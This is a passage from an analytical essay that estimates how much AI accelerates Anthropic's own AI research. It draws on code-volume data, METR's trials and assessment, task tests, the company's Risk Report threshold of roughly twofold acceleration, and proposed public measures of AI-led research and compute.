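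| σ | How much faster AI makes coding | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83-fold |
| 3 | 4.2-fold | 95% | 3.07-fold |

The result is stable because researchers can choose how to spend their time. If extra code is of little use without more thinking, they shift hours to thinking, and they would produce eight times as much code only with a very large speed-up in coding. If code is a good substitute for other work, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up gives the same eightfold rise. This assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, and Kwa admits that some may write code because it has become fun.

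The weakest assumption is that every line is as useful as before. In METR's 2025 trial of AI tools, developers who could use AI wrote perhaps 1.83 times as many lines per task, though the estimate was very uncertain. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, useful output rose 4.4-fold, and the uplift is about 1.8-fold to 2.1-fold in a version of the model that separates routine from important code. Padding probably cannot explain most of the recent rise, because AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times its old level, and that figure reached 5.8 times in the next quarter.

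Some of the code also does work that nobody would have done by hand, so counting all the time it would have taken a person as time saved would exaggerate the gain. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5-fold from coding agents alone, but others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

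Evidence from the wider software industry suggests a larger discount. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), as described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match. If finished work at Anthropic lagged behind activity to the same degree on a logarithmic scale, eight times as much code would mean only about 1.7 times as much finished work. The comparison is rough because a software release is not a research result, but it is a good reason to doubt any uplift calculated from code alone.

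The gap between activity and results may come partly from the time people need to check AI's output. Anthropic's engineers found in early 2026 that reviewing code had become a bottleneck. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

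Wilmers and colleagues also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Anthropic hiring more productive people therefore cannot explain the increase, but employees may have adopted the tools when they had more to do.

### Trials and task tests

A randomised trial can separate the effect of AI from these other influences. In its 2025 trial, METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of their tasks. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20 per cent.

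The models in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown is not evidence of how today's models affect developers' speed. The developers' misjudgement is still relevant, because most uplift figures depend on staff's own estimates. The developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. If Anthropic's staff made the same error in March, the fourfold uplift they estimated was just under threefold. Some of the developers' error came from inexperience with AI, which is hardly a problem at Anthropic.

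In its February progress report, METR (2026) published newer data on how AI accelerates developers. But according to Kwa, METR could no longer run the same kind of trial because developers too strongly preferred working with AI. In a METR survey, engineers and researchers estimated their own uplift at around twofold. A trial limited to people willing to give up AI would probably understate its effect, since those who gain most are the least likely to take part. A company could avoid this by choosing at random which teams get a new model first. That would measure the gain over the previous model without making anyone work without AI.

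Task tests measure what a model can do by itself. Anthropic's recent models have all exceeded the human reference levels on the company's research tasks. On the task of speeding up a training program, Claude Opus 4 achieved about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview later reached 52-fold. Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so only comparisons on the same task are informative.

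Researchers can also give AI a whole project. In April 2026, Anthropic gave agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

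Choosing the next step in research is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64 per cent of cases. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, scored 51 per cent.

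These were moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 others, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. If researchers choose badly at one moment in ten, Mythos Preview would make the better choice about a quarter of the time. The improvement from 51 to 64 per cent is evidence that models' judgement is getting better, but the test does not establish that it is better than researchers' judgement.

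### From "not yet" to "roughly two"

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) combined such evidence into an overall judgement. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said AI made its research significantly faster, though it did not yet believe the work was twice as fast as it would be without AI. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that the company had become less sure of its "low" risk rating because its best task-based tests had saturated.

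The private version was less certain than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was an acceleration factor just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

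METR's criticism is fair, because none of these measurements is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and the public wording made the threshold seem further away than Anthropic privately thought it might be. To its credit, Anthropic gave an outside reviewer the less comforting version. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was also moderately reassured by how much alarming information Anthropic had published voluntarily.

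Later estimates did not rise steadily. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. In early November, about a week before the amendment that declared the threshold met, Anthropic said in its prospectus only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR's own assessment, also published in early November, drew on much more evidence than any survey. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and saw data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). One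 team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but called this figure substantially uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thought AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon do so. Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

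The 80 per cent figure matters because Anthropic's threshold requires double the pace expected without AI as well as double the fastest past pace. Suppose the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 times its old level, so Anthropic is moving about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. At that share, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times its old level to be double the pace without AI. That figure is well above METR's central estimate, though METR would not be surprised by one that high. Anthropic can still meet the condition by forecast if it expects AI's contribution to keep growing.

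Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI's share is smaller. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but researchers also need compute for experiments. Tadepalli argues that when researchers become more productive, their company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments, in proportion to the gain. Counting that extra compute separately brings AI's share below half. If the share were exactly half, Anthropic would be moving only a third faster than it would without AI.

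This argument assumes that Anthropic followed the incentive, which the company could confirm or refute by publishing how much its research compute has grown. But if Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers productive enough to use it, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. Anthropic's policy distinguishes automation from more compute but does not explain how to count compute that a company buys because of automation.

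Outsiders cannot settle these disputes without the evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers move faster. This is a reasonable motive for a company worried about the pace of AI, but Anthropic could also have wanted to protect its lead.

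### The measures proposed in September 2026

On September 17, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies regularly publish three kinds of measurement: how much AI research and development AI itself does, how well people can oversee and stop AI agents, and how companies divide their compute. Anthropic also published its own current measurements.

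The measure closest to the acceleration threshold is the share of research done by AI. According to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. If that work had cost people no time at all, and AI had given no help with the rest, people would have had only 74 per cent of the work left to do. The resulting speed-up is

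1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

Since staff report much larger gains, either most of the uplift comes from AI's help with work that people still lead, or the staff must be badly mistaken. The share will become a better guide as it rises. The same formula gives a speed-up of 2 at 50 per cent and 10 at 90 per cent, so automating the last tenth of the work adds far more speed than automating the first. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and nearly automates it fully by the end of that year. This is a bold forecast from a short data series, and it assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate.

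Anthropic also reported that AI-driven research used about 12 per cent of its AI research and development compute in the week of July 13 to 20, and that safety work used about 6 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

If the 26 per cent of work led by Claude is the same work that used 12 per cent of the compute, it used about two-fifths as much compute as an equal amount of work led by people. People would then still lead most of the compute-heavy experiments, which fits METR's finding about the most important parts of training. But the two figures may cover different weeks or define AI-led work differently. A single week can also be unusual, for example if a large experiment starts or ends in it.

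These measures would be more useful if several companies published them with the same definitions. Otherwise, a company could report a lower share of AI-led research by having an employee formally approve each decision. It could also make its safety work look larger by counting research that also improves its products.

The outside evaluators that Anthropic has promised to admit would also monitor these measurements. They would come from several independent organisations and have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. METR had less access than this during its visit, which began before the proposal. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and partway through the visit Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion about that division, so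 nobody outside the company has verified the 6 per cent.

### Which measures would move first

If AI starts to accelerate its own development, the signs should appear in roughly this order: a model becomes able to do a piece of research, staff delegate that work to it, training methods improve faster, and the next models score higher.

| Measure | When it should move | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
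| Tests of research tasks and judgement | Before staff delegate the work | Models pass every test, or staff do not use the new ability |
| Share of research led by AI, and its share of compute | As staff delegate | Companies change what counts as AI-led |
| Code merged and hours worked by agents | As staff delegate | More activity without more useful results |
| Staff estimates of uplift | As the work speeds up | People overestimate their own gains |
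| Internal estimates of algorithmic efficiency | Before the next model is ready | Gains in small experiments do not carry over to large models |
| Capability index | After several new models | Noise, and tuning for benchmarks |

The leading measures matter most for Anthropic's threshold, because the company can cross it by expecting a doubling, but they are also the least direct measures of progress. A rise in the share of research led by AI could mean that AI is taking over easy work that never limited the company's progress. Algorithmic efficiency is probably the best compromise, since it measures a result of research and changes before the finished models do. In its spring review, METR recommended tracking algorithmic efficiency along with spending on each input to research. In the autumn, METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress but could not publish them.

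The figures for code suggest that AI could have caused only a small part of the acceleration at its start, but a much larger part by spring 2026. METR dates the change of pace to October 2025, and in that quarter code per engineer was only about 2.5 times its old level. Kwa's simplest formula converts this into a 1.6-fold uplift, and Redwood Research's formula converts that uplift into overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. By spring 2026 code per engineer was eight times its old level, which the same formulas convert into overall progress about 1.5 times as fast. The small effect at the start agrees with METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025.
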